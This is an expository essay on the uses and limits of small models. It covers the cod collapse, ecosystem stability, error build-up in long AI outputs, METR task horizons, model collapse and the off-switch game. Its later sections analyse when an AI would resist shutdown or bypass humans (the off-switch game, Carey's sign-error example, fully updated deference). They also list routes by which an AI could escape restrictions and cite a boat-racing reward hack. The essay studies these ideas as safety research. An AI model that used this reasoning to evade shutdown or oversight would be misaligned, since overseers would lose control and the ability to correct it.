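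Canadian managers aimed to catch about 20% of the fishable stock each year, which they had chosen as a cautious target. They greatly overestimated the stock, so their situation matches the table's last row rather than Schaefer's equation with the quota set too high.

In *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse* (1996), Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire blame the overestimates partly on the use of commercial catch rates to track the stock. Cod gather in dense groups that trawler crews were good at finding, so the crews could keep filling their nets while the total number of fish fell. Politics made the problem worse. In 1989 scientists calculated that the 20% policy allowed a catch of about 125,000 tonnes, but the government set the quota at 235,000 because it feared the effect of a lower quota on fishing communities.

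A better equation would not have corrected those estimates or changed that decision, but the models were still partly at fault. The 20% target came from a calculation that balances how fast each young fish gains weight against its risk of dying naturally. This calculation takes the number of young fish as given, so it could not show that too few adults might produce too few young. Walters and Maguire include this danger in their lessons because many people had assumed that a fish that lays millions of eggs was safe from it.

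Schaefer's equation predicts the recovery less well. With the invented numbers above and no fishing, a stock that has fallen to 1% of K returns to half of K in less than 12 years. Canada's moratorium on northern cod lasted 32 years, until 2024, and the stock was still far below its 1960s size when it ended. Some fishing had continued, and capelin, the cod's main prey, had collapsed too. The equation doesn't include prey, so r and K stay the same whatever happens to the rest of the sea.

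The cod example supports part of the critics' case. The errors that led to the closure came mainly from measurement and politics. But managers had calculated the safe catch as if they knew the size of the stock, which is what Thompson and Smith mean by optimising in model-land. A small model could have included uncertainty about the stock size, and the calculated safe catch would then have been lower.

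### Dangers that a solvable model leaves out

Small models are also distrusted because they can leave out something that matters, as they did with the financial sector and the capelin. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) asks what a model would have to contain before anyone could use it to judge whether an argument that AI would cause human extinction is sound. The paper considers the hypothesis that virtually any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. It calls this hypothesis Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, after the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

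They explain their method with an argument about a rocket. Alice points her rocket at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle their disagreement, whatever it predicts. A useful model can be inaccurate in many ways, but it must include a moving Moon, a direction for the rocket and a travel time.

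The argument for extinction has four steps:

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because ideas such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An AI with a flawed goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their bodies and their environment. An AI might also find it useful to remove people who would resist.
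4. Restrictions on a sufficiently powerful AI will fail.

To illustrate the last step, Kovarik and colleagues imagine a robot whose owners draw a chalk circle around it and tell it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, build a second robot, rub out the chalk, or do something nobody had thought of.

They use these steps to derive four conditions that a model must meet to be informative about the argument, and they add a fifth that applies to any argument.

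| Condition | An example that fails it |
|---|---|
| The things people care about are not basic elements of the model | A model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle virtually anything | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue whose parts are inert |
| Some outcomes represent human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| The AI has at least one way round restrictions: other agents or powerful processes that respond flexibly, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or effects that its designers did not know about | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
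| The modeller chose or designed the model to be reasonably accurate | Chess, as a model of war between medieval kingdoms |

A model must meet all five conditions, but that is not enough. For a proof, a team of outstanding experts must also be able to find the AI's best strategies in the model and show that nothing much better exists, as experts have done for some forms of poker. The real world meets the five conditions, but nobody can solve it.

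Each condition makes a model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that any model that meets them all will be too complex to analyse rigorously. Experiments are the alternative, but they might require building ever more powerful AI, and so running the risk being studied. The researchers conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to detect the risk of extinction from AI. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true, and the hypothesis concerns only optimisation without limit, which may be impossible in practice.

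All the small models of AI described so far fail at least one of these conditions. In the payoff table, for example, "test" is only the name of an action, and no outcome represents extinction. These are not faults, because the table was not meant to evaluate this argument, but they mean that a reader could learn nothing about extinction from a reassuring equilibrium in the table.

The obvious objection is that this reasoning could protect a claim from any test, even if the claim is false. A believer in the danger can reject a model in which AI stays under control as too simple, and can say that real systems that behave well are not powerful enough yet.

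Kovarik and colleagues can partly defend their argument, because their conditions rule out alarming models as readily as reassuring ones. A simple model in which AI kills everyone is therefore no better as evidence than a reassuring one. An uninformative model also gives no reason to change the estimated probability of extinction, so anyone who treats the failure of reassuring models as a sign of danger is misusing the argument.

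They also suggest dividing the question into parts that simpler models can handle. The argument needs all four of its steps, so refuting one is enough to defeat it. A model of one step does not have to meet the conditions that come from the others. Researchers can already study some of the steps in existing systems. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, for example, an AI scored well by going round in circles, which its designers had not foreseen. The weakness of this approach is that the steps may interact. A restriction that holds an AI with nothing to gain from escaping may fail against one whose flawed goal gives it a reason to escape.

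### Where defenders and critics disagree

Few people on either side reject all small models or trust all of them. Pfleiderer says that economists have no real alternative to simplified models, and Epstein never claimed that every model can forecast. Their disagreements come down to more specific questions, which only particular cases can settle:

- Does the result survive when someone changes an assumption? Schaefer's equation gives opposite answers for a fixed quota and a fixed share of the stock. Defenders hope that the results that matter are sturdier than this.
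- Does the agent in the model resemble the AI that developers actually train? A theorem about an agent that pursues one goal perfectly may not apply to a neural network.
- Who chooses the payoffs in a game, and would someone with different views choose numbers that reverse the conclusion?
- Can anyone measure the number that decides the outcome?
- How far can developers optimise an imperfect measure before the results get worse, and can a small model locate that point for a large system?
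- If researchers show that something can happen in a tiny network, how much does this add to the evidence that it happens in a large one?
- Can researchers test a small model of training by training real systems? Where they can, it has a chance to build up the record of successes and failures that Thompson and Smith ask for.

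## Does the result survive a changed assumption? Ecosystems, long outputs and recycled data

In Schaefer's fishery equation, a stock that dies out under a fixed quota recovers if the catch is instead a fixed share of the stock. Three well-known conclusions from small models are just as sensitive to a single assumption: that large ecosystems should be unstable, that long AI outputs should go wrong, and that AI systems trained on the output of earlier systems should deteriorate.

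### May's random ecosystems

Ecologists long believed that complexity makes an ecosystem more stable. Dunne's *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* traces the idea to at least 1880. Robert MacArthur argued in 1955 that a food web is more stable if energy can take many paths through it. Charles Elton pointed out that invading species do best on farmland, where few species live, and that plagues of leaf-eating insects strike northern forests but not the far more diverse tropical ones.

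In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had moved into ecology, worked out what would happen if species affected one another at random. His model is a matrix whose entries give the effect of each species on the growth of each other species, when all the populations are close to a fixed point. It depends on four numbers:

- S is the number of species.
- C, the connectance, is the probability that one species directly affects another.
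- σ is the typical strength of these effects (their standard deviation). They average zero, so helpful and harmful effects balance.
- d is the rate at which each species would return to its fixed point if the others had no effect on it. May set it to 1.

Without interactions, every eigenvalue is −1, so all disturbances die out. Interactions spread the eigenvalues over a disc centred on −1 with radius σ√(SC). When the radius exceeds 1, the disc extends past zero, so some eigenvalues have positive real parts and the ecosystem is unstable. The radius grows only as the square root of SC because the roughly SC effects on each species have random signs and partly cancel.

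With 100 species, a connectance of 0.1 and a σ of 0.5, about ten others affect each species, and σ√(SC) is 0.5 × √10, or 1.58. The rightmost eigenvalue is about 0.58, so some small disturbance grows by almost 80% per unit of time. For the same C and σ, the formula's limit of stability is 40 species.

May knew that large ecosystems such as rainforests exist. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes his paper as "something of a polemic" against the prevailing view, and his model as a null model, a baseline for comparison. If random ecosystems of this size are unstable, real ones must differ from random ones in some way that keeps them stable. May urged ecologists to look for these "devious strategies", and his paper suggested one, dividing species into separate groups. A system of 12 species with 15% of the possible links placed at random is almost never stable, but it is stable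 35% of the time if the same number of links connects species only within three groups of four.

May's result led theorists to ask which features of real ecosystems break his assumptions, instead of taking for granted that complexity brings stability. They published hundreds of studies on the question. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) lists several changes that can violate his criterion, including modular structure, effects that depend on population sizes, and interactions among more than two species at once.

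### Predators and prey

A particularly unrealistic assumption in May's matrix is that the effect of wolves on deer is independent of the effect of deer on wolves. Wolves eat deer, so more wolves means fewer deer, while more deer means more wolves. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) kept May's distribution of strengths but gave the two effects in each interacting pair opposite signs.

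The earlier model of two quantities that feed each other shows why this helps. When each quantity raised the other with strength k, disturbances grew if k was above 1. Now let y raise x while x lowers y:

rate of change of x = −x + k·y

rate of change of y = −y − k·x

The eigenvalues are now complex, and their real part is −1 however large k is. Extra deer feed more wolves, which eat the extra deer. The two populations oscillate, but the oscillations always die out.

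In a large matrix with normally distributed strengths, opposite signs multiply σ√(SC) by 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. This lowers the example ecosystem's value from 1.58 to 0.57, so the ecosystem becomes stable with the same number of species, connectance and σ.

The factor is above zero because the two effects in a pair usually differ in strength. Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, which reuses May's title, separates each pair's effects into a balanced exchange and a leftover imbalance. In the simplest version of his stability test, only the imbalance can amplify a disturbance. Allesina and Tang found that if the pairs in a predator–prey network are coupled tightly enough, May's limit on size disappears and the network can be stable however large it is.

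They also simulated 1,000 matrices at a time to find the largest ecosystem with at least a 50% chance of being stable. The results below use the same connectance and σ as the example.

| How the species interact | Largest number of species |
|---|---|
| Each pair helps each other | 16 |
| Each pair competes | 17 |
| At random, as in May's model | 50 |
| As predators and prey, in a realistic food web (the "niche" model) | 149 |
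| As predators and prey, paired at random | 314 |

The simulated limit for May's model is 50 rather than 40 because his formula is exact only for very large systems.

Adding realism can move the answer in either direction. In these simulations, the structure of real food webs halved the limit, although ecologists had expected it to help stability. An ecosystem of 200 species would be unstable in May's model, stable with predators and prey paired at random, and unstable again with the niche model's food web. The effect of weak interactions also varies. For a given σ, having many of them makes predator–prey networks less stable and mixtures of competition and mutual help more stable, but makes no difference to May's random networks.

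Anyone who uses such a matrix for people and AI systems therefore needs to know the signs of the effects as well as their strengths. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* models people and AI systems that learn from one another's beliefs, and all the weights in its worked example are positive, as in the first row of the table. Positive effects cannot cancel, so in a large network the deciding number grows in proportion to S rather than to its square root. For the ecosystem of 100 species, it would be about 3.9 if all the effects were positive.

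### Stability in the laboratory

Elton and May also meant different things by stability. From 1982 David Tilman ran an experiment on more than 200 grassland plots in Minnesota. Plots with more plant species had a steadier total mass of plants from year to year, but the populations of individual species were no steadier. Species that do badly in a dry year can leave room for others that do well, so the total can stay steady while individual populations vary. May used eigenvalues to determine whether every population returns to a fixed point, so Tilman's result does not contradict him.

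In 2022, Jiliang Hu, Jeff Gore and co-workers tested models like May's more directly. MIT News' *What drives ecosystems to instability?* describes the experiments. They grew communities of two to 48 bacterial species and added nutrients to strengthen the interactions between them. Better-fed populations grow larger and change their surroundings more, for example by making them more acidic.

With few species and weak interactions, all the species survived at steady levels. As the researchers added species or strengthened the interactions, some species died out and the rest settled at steady levels. With further increases, the populations kept fluctuating. The theory had predicted this sequence from the number of species and the statistics of their interactions, without information about which species affected which.

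The middle stage does not appear in May's analysis, which starts from a fixed point where every species is present and considers only small disturbances. Hu, Barbier and colleagues (2025), in *Collective dynamical regimes predict invasion success and impacts in microbial communities*, use a model that can follow a community further:

rate of change of Nᵢ = Nᵢ(1 − Σ αᵢⱼNⱼ) + D

Nᵢ is the abundance of species i, and αᵢⱼ is how strongly species j inhibits species i. The sum includes species i's inhibition of itself, with αᵢᵢ = 1. D is the small, steady rate at which new individuals arrive from outside. Hu and colleagues draw αᵢⱼ at random, much as May did, but populations in this model can shrink almost to nothing or fluctuate indefinitely.

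A community that leaves its fixed point also need not collapse. In the 2025 experiments, 17 communities each started with 20 species. Eight fluctuated and nine stabilized, and the fluctuating communities kept about twice as many species as the stable ones.

Under the same conditions, however, the fluctuating communities, which were more diverse, were easier to invade than the stable ones, contrary to what Elton had expected. A newly introduced species established itself in eight of 61 attempts in the fluctuating communities, compared with one of 60 in the stable ones. But when Hu and colleagues started their model with a larger pool of species, invasions became less likely. Whether more diverse communities resist invasion better therefore depends on what made them diverse.

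These experiments could not test Allesina and Tang's reversal. According to MIT News, the theory the team was testing implies that only the strength of interactions matters, not their type. But most of the bacteria competed with one another, so the experiments could not show whether a community of predators and prey would behave the same way.

### Errors in long outputs

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that language models have a basic flaw. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the earlier ones. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of acceptable answers, independently of the others, and that the text can never return. Then the probability that it is still acceptable after n tokens is

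(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% after 10,000. LeCun concluded that the approach could not be made reliable over long outputs and that researchers should develop other kinds of model. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) notes that people have used the argument to predict a firm limit on what such systems can do.

Now suppose that a text which has gone wrong has a probability r of getting back on track at each token, for example because the model notices a mistake and corrects it. In the long run, texts go off track as often as they return, so

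(share on track) × e = (share off track) × r

and the share on track is r/(r + e). If r is 0.01, ten times e, this share is 91%, and it stays there however long the text becomes. Even if r is only a tenth of e, the share levels off at 9%, whereas in LeCun's version it approaches zero.

The probability that the model never makes a mistake is still (1 − e)ⁿ. Recovery matters when only the final result counts, as with a program the model can debug before handing it over. It does not help if the mistake is deleting the only copy of a database. Suppose one error in a hundred is irreversible, with e at 0.001 and r at 0.01 as before. The chance of avoiding an irreversible error is then about 91% over 10,000 tokens, but only about one in 9,000 over a million. This chance still declines exponentially with length, though about a hundred times more slowly than the chance of making no mistakes at all.

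*Beyond Exponential Decay* replaces the assumption that every token is equally risky with the proposal that a few key tokens, such as those where a model chooses a method, carry most of the risk. If one token in a hundred is a key token with an error rate of 0.001 and the rest are safe, a text of 10,000 tokens has a 90% chance of being free of errors. But if the number of key tokens keeps growing in proportion to the text's length, the chance falls to one in 22,000 at a million tokens. In that case, the new assumption only delays the decline, which recovery from every error would prevent.

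Errors can also cause further errors. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) reports that two language models predicted the last digit of an answer better when given the correct earlier digits than when they had generated those digits themselves. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model that nobody has fitted to data. In it, each earlier error makes later ones more likely, so the error rate at step t is approximately q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, where q is the error rate when all the earlier steps are correct and c is the strength of the effect. With c at 0.001, an error is about 2.7 times as likely at step 1,000 as at step 1.

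*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) explains that clustered errors can make the true chance of a fully correct answer lower or higher than the formula gives. It is lower if one misunderstanding spoils everything that follows, and higher if one correct step makes many later ones easy. The paper calls the formula an "intuition pump" rather than a precise bound. LeCun's conclusion therefore depends on how real errors behave, which researchers can study in existing systems.

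### What success on long tasks shows

The most widely used evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps) a set of software tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works on them.

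*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a simple model roughly fits METR's early results. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length, and its time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. This is LeCun's formula with minutes of human work in place of tokens.

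The model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the estimates were. He suggested that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

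So in 2025 the evidence fit the shape of LeCun's curve fairly well, but it supported his conclusion much less, because the failure rate was falling fast. A horizon of 59 minutes implies a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute of human work. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article on METR's November 2026 update, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If half of such attempts succeed and a working week is 40 hours, the failure rate is about 0.03% per minute, lower by a factor of about 40. The comparison is rough because METR has changed its tasks since the earlier estimate.

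A defender of the formula can fit these results by choosing a smaller e, but then the formula no longer sets a practical limit. LeCun's pessimism required e to be both large and fixed, and the mathematics doesn't require it to be either.

The exact horizons are uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. METR has since added longer tasks, but the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes capabilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

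METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear goals that a computer can check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Does an agent become safer as a task goes on?

Ord soon gave up the constant failure rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a model with one more parameter. In this model, an agent whose 50% horizon is h completes a task of length t with probability

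0.5^((t/h)ᵏ)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6. The value for people was 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for an agent and a person with the same horizon.

| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
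| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

This may be evidence that agents recover from errors, or that getting through the early steps makes the later ones easier. But a mixture of easier and harder tasks could produce the same pattern, as Ord had warned in a 2025 footnote.

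Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half of its tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half, and that its failure rate never changes during a task. It then completes 47% of 100-minute tasks and 25% of 1,000-minute tasks. Someone who assumed that all tasks had the same half-life would calculate from the 47% that the agent should complete only about 0.05% of 1,000-minute tasks. On seeing that it completes 25%, they would wrongly conclude that its failure rate falls as it works.

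Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this problem is general. If tasks can differ in difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 is compatible with any k of 0.6 or more within each task, including values above 1, and more data of the same kind cannot show which value is correct.

Real tasks do differ in how reliably a model completes them. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

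Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, completing a one-hour task four times is as hard as completing a four-hour task with the same failure rate once. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four attempts should therefore be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. If the rate rises during a task, four short tasks are easier than one long one, so the horizon for four successes should be more than a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon for four successes was only about 2.3 times shorter. In his model this corresponds to a k of about 1.6, which would mean that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Hamilton's fit seemed to show.

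This answer also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task. Zhao tested this assumption in four experiments on two open reasoning models. When he asked for twice as many steps, accuracy on the shared first steps fell every time. Much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read in the prompt. A long task can therefore be harder from the start, before any errors have accumulated.

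METR's curve shows how agents' success changes with task length, but not how well agents recover from errors. Researchers can measure recovery by scoring agents step by step, or by giving them the same task at different lengths.

### Training on recycled data

Language models learn largely from text on the web, and a growing share of that text comes from other language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues studied the effect of repeating this over many generations. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on text generated by the previous one. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this deterioration model collapse.

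If a fact appears in 1% of documents and each generation of models learns from 100 documents written by the one before, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions the fact. If none does, the next model never writes about it, and no later generation can learn it. Rare facts disappear first, and variety keeps shrinking because lost facts are never recovered. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which small populations lose rare genes by chance.

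Information lost in one generation is not recovered when each generation's data replace all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues instead keep the old data, including the original human data, and add each new generation's output to them.

Suppose every generation estimates an unknown number by averaging the data it has. The first batch of data is real, and each later batch is scattered around the previous generation's estimate. Each batch's average differs from the number at the batch's center by a random error whose expected square is v.

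If each batch of data replaces the last, each generation adds a full new error to the earlier ones, so the expected squared error after n generations is n × v.

If the batches accumulate, generation n averages n batches. The first n − 1 average out to the previous estimate, and the new batch is centred on that estimate too. The new error therefore moves the average by only 1/n of its size, and the expected squared error is

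v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 generations, replacing the data gives an error of 100v and accumulating it gives 1.63v, although by then only 1% of the accumulated data is real. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same bound for linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of inputs to data. They also trained language models on children's stories, and other networks on molecules and photographs of faces. Performance got worse when they replaced the data, but not when they accumulated it.

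Shumailov and colleagues had already seen signs of this in their experiments. When they kept 10% of the original data in every generation, performance fell only slightly. Many people nevertheless took the paper as a forecast that training on its own output would ruin AI. Old web pages stay online when a new model is released, so it is more realistic to assume that data accumulates than that new data replaces old.

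But accumulation is also a generous assumption because the hundredth generation trains on 100 times as much data as the first. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2025), Kazdan and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size. Performance declined slowly, without the rapid collapse they saw when they replaced the data.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob and colleagues, shows that adding more data may stop improving a model even if only one training example in a thousand is synthetic. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser's bound, because an error can stay within a fixed multiple of its original size and still never shrink to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count a bounded error as avoiding collapse, while Dohmatob and colleagues require the error to shrink to zero. In *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues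 identify eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argue that several of the most prominent predictions depend on conditions that poorly match how developers train models.

The kind of synthetic text also matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang et al., 2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased web text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training on rephrased text produced no sign of collapse, but mixtures that included newly generated, textbook-style material showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. The experiments covered single rounds of training, so they do not show what would happen after many generations of models.

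## Is the agent in the model the agent that gets trained? Shutdown and power-seeking

Many arguments about advanced AI start from an agent that has a goal and always picks the action that serves it best. Such an agent is easy to analyse because its goal and beliefs determine what it does. Developers, however, build AI systems by training a neural network until its outputs score well, and nobody writes down what goal, if any, the network ends up with. Of two well-known results about ideal agents, the first gives conditions under which an AI would let people switch it off, and the second implies that under most goals it would not.

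### The off-switch game

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up the worry about shutdown as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that has to fetch coffee can resist shutdown without a survival instinct, because it needs to stay on to get the coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a robot would leave its off switch alone.

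In their game, the robot is considering one action, which has a value U to a human. U can be positive or negative. The human knows U but cannot write it down for the robot, which has only probabilities for it. The robot's aim is to do what is best for the human. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. The result is worth U.
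- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, for a result of U, or switches the robot off, for a result of 0.

A human who never makes mistakes allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so waiting always gives the larger of U and 0. On average, waiting is therefore at least as good as the other two choices, which give U and 0. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

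Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a perfect human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the human stops the bad actions. This requires the human's choice to depend on U. If lightning hit the switch half the time, regardless of whether the action was good, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

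Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This falls to 2, the value of acting at once, when ε is 0.4. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, and p is at least a half, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and waiting is worth 10(p − ε). Waiting is better when ε is below 1 − p. So the robot should defer as long as the human is less likely to make a mistake than the robot acting alone. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the action is good, it should defer only if the human is right more than 99% of the time. An AI that learns more about what people want therefore has less reason to defer to them, unless they also make fewer mistakes.

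Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is entirely bad. For example, they say a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies. Such a robot defers more often but is less useful, and in their simulations it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

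### Different kinds of human error

To study human error, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) shows that neither assumption is necessary. Five numbers determine the robot's best choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case.

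The two kinds of mistake reduce the value of waiting by different amounts. If the human blocks a share x of the good actions and allows a share y of the bad ones, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 6x − 4y. When the human approves everything, waiting is worth 2, the same as acting at once. It is also worth 2 when the human stops every bad action but blocks two thirds of the good ones.

The size of a possible loss matters too. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good and the human errs 5% of the time. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so the robot acts. If a bad action would instead lose 100, acting is worth 8.9 and waiting about 9.36, so even a confident robot has a reason to ask first.

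### An error in the robot's own beliefs

All these calculations use the robot's own beliefs, which a programming error can corrupt. Carey (2017) works through an example in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an AI tries to serve a person's goals while working out what they are.

In Carey's model, an AI can choose between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the AI value the harmful version at +54. The faulty AI then prefers the risky action whatever the human tells it. It therefore causes the −50 outcome in 5% of all cases, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever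 orders the human gives.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the AI decides whether to obey it. The AI calculates that continuing is worth more than shutting down, and the human's order gives it no information that would correct the sign of its estimate.

Carey then considers an AI with a separate piece of code that makes it obey every shutdown order. The human can now ask for the safe action and order a shutdown if the AI does something else. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the AI works properly and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. The arrangement fails again if the faulty AI can find a route on which it never receives the order. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down makes even a working AI switch itself off. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have expected removes that problem, but the AI will still avoid the shutdown switch if doing so brings the slightest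 benefit.

People need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, possibly the AI's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that those beliefs are sound. Carey would rather rely on one small module that engineers can check than on the accuracy of everything the AI believes about human preferences.

### Learning first and deferring never

Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision whether to press the switch. A real AI could learn from conversations, books and years of observation. If the robot can disable the switch, learn U in these ways, and then act only if U is positive, doing so is worth 6 in the worked example. That is as much as deferring to a perfect human and more than deferring to anyone who sometimes makes mistakes.

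Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a wiki about AI alignment, develops this objection. In its example, an AI believes one of three goals is right, but is unsure which, and starts to pursue the first. When it sees its programmers approach the off switch, it concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally likely. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that a compromise between those two goals would score 4, while after a shutdown, people left to themselves would score 6 on the right goal. Shutting down is then better than the compromise. But if the AI could avoid shutdown, learn which goal is right and then score 9, it would do that instead. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

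The article was part of a dispute between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is sceptical of this approach, and Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which favours it. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates MIRI's objection with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but isn't sure what colour that is. The AI would have a reason to consult people until it learned the colour. After that it would have no reason to listen to them, because it was never uncertain about whether they wanted paperclips.

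An AI that has really learned what people want does no harm when it stops deferring to them. The objection therefore depends on whether the AI considers the right goal among its possibilities and can recognise the evidence for it. Arbital accepts that if researchers could guarantee both, they would already have largely solved the alignment problem. But an off switch is meant for the cases where they have failed, and in those cases uncertainty about human preferences offers little protection. Carey's sign error is one such case, since no amount of evidence leads that AI to the right answer.

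### When the human and the AI know different things

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. The human is still perfectly rational and the AI still has the same aims, yet it can be best for both if the AI sometimes bypasses the human.

In the main example, a person wants an AI to run some code that deletes files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. Neither can tell the other. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

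| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. The average value of running the code is −1 on version 1.0, so the person refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the person agrees. The average over all four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The person still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The average is now (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, because they gain the +3 and still avoid the −5.

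If the AI could tell the person which type of code it had, always deferring would be best. The person would run legacy code only on version 1.0 and modern code only on version 2.0, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But they prove that a limited increase in what the AI can say can make it defer less.

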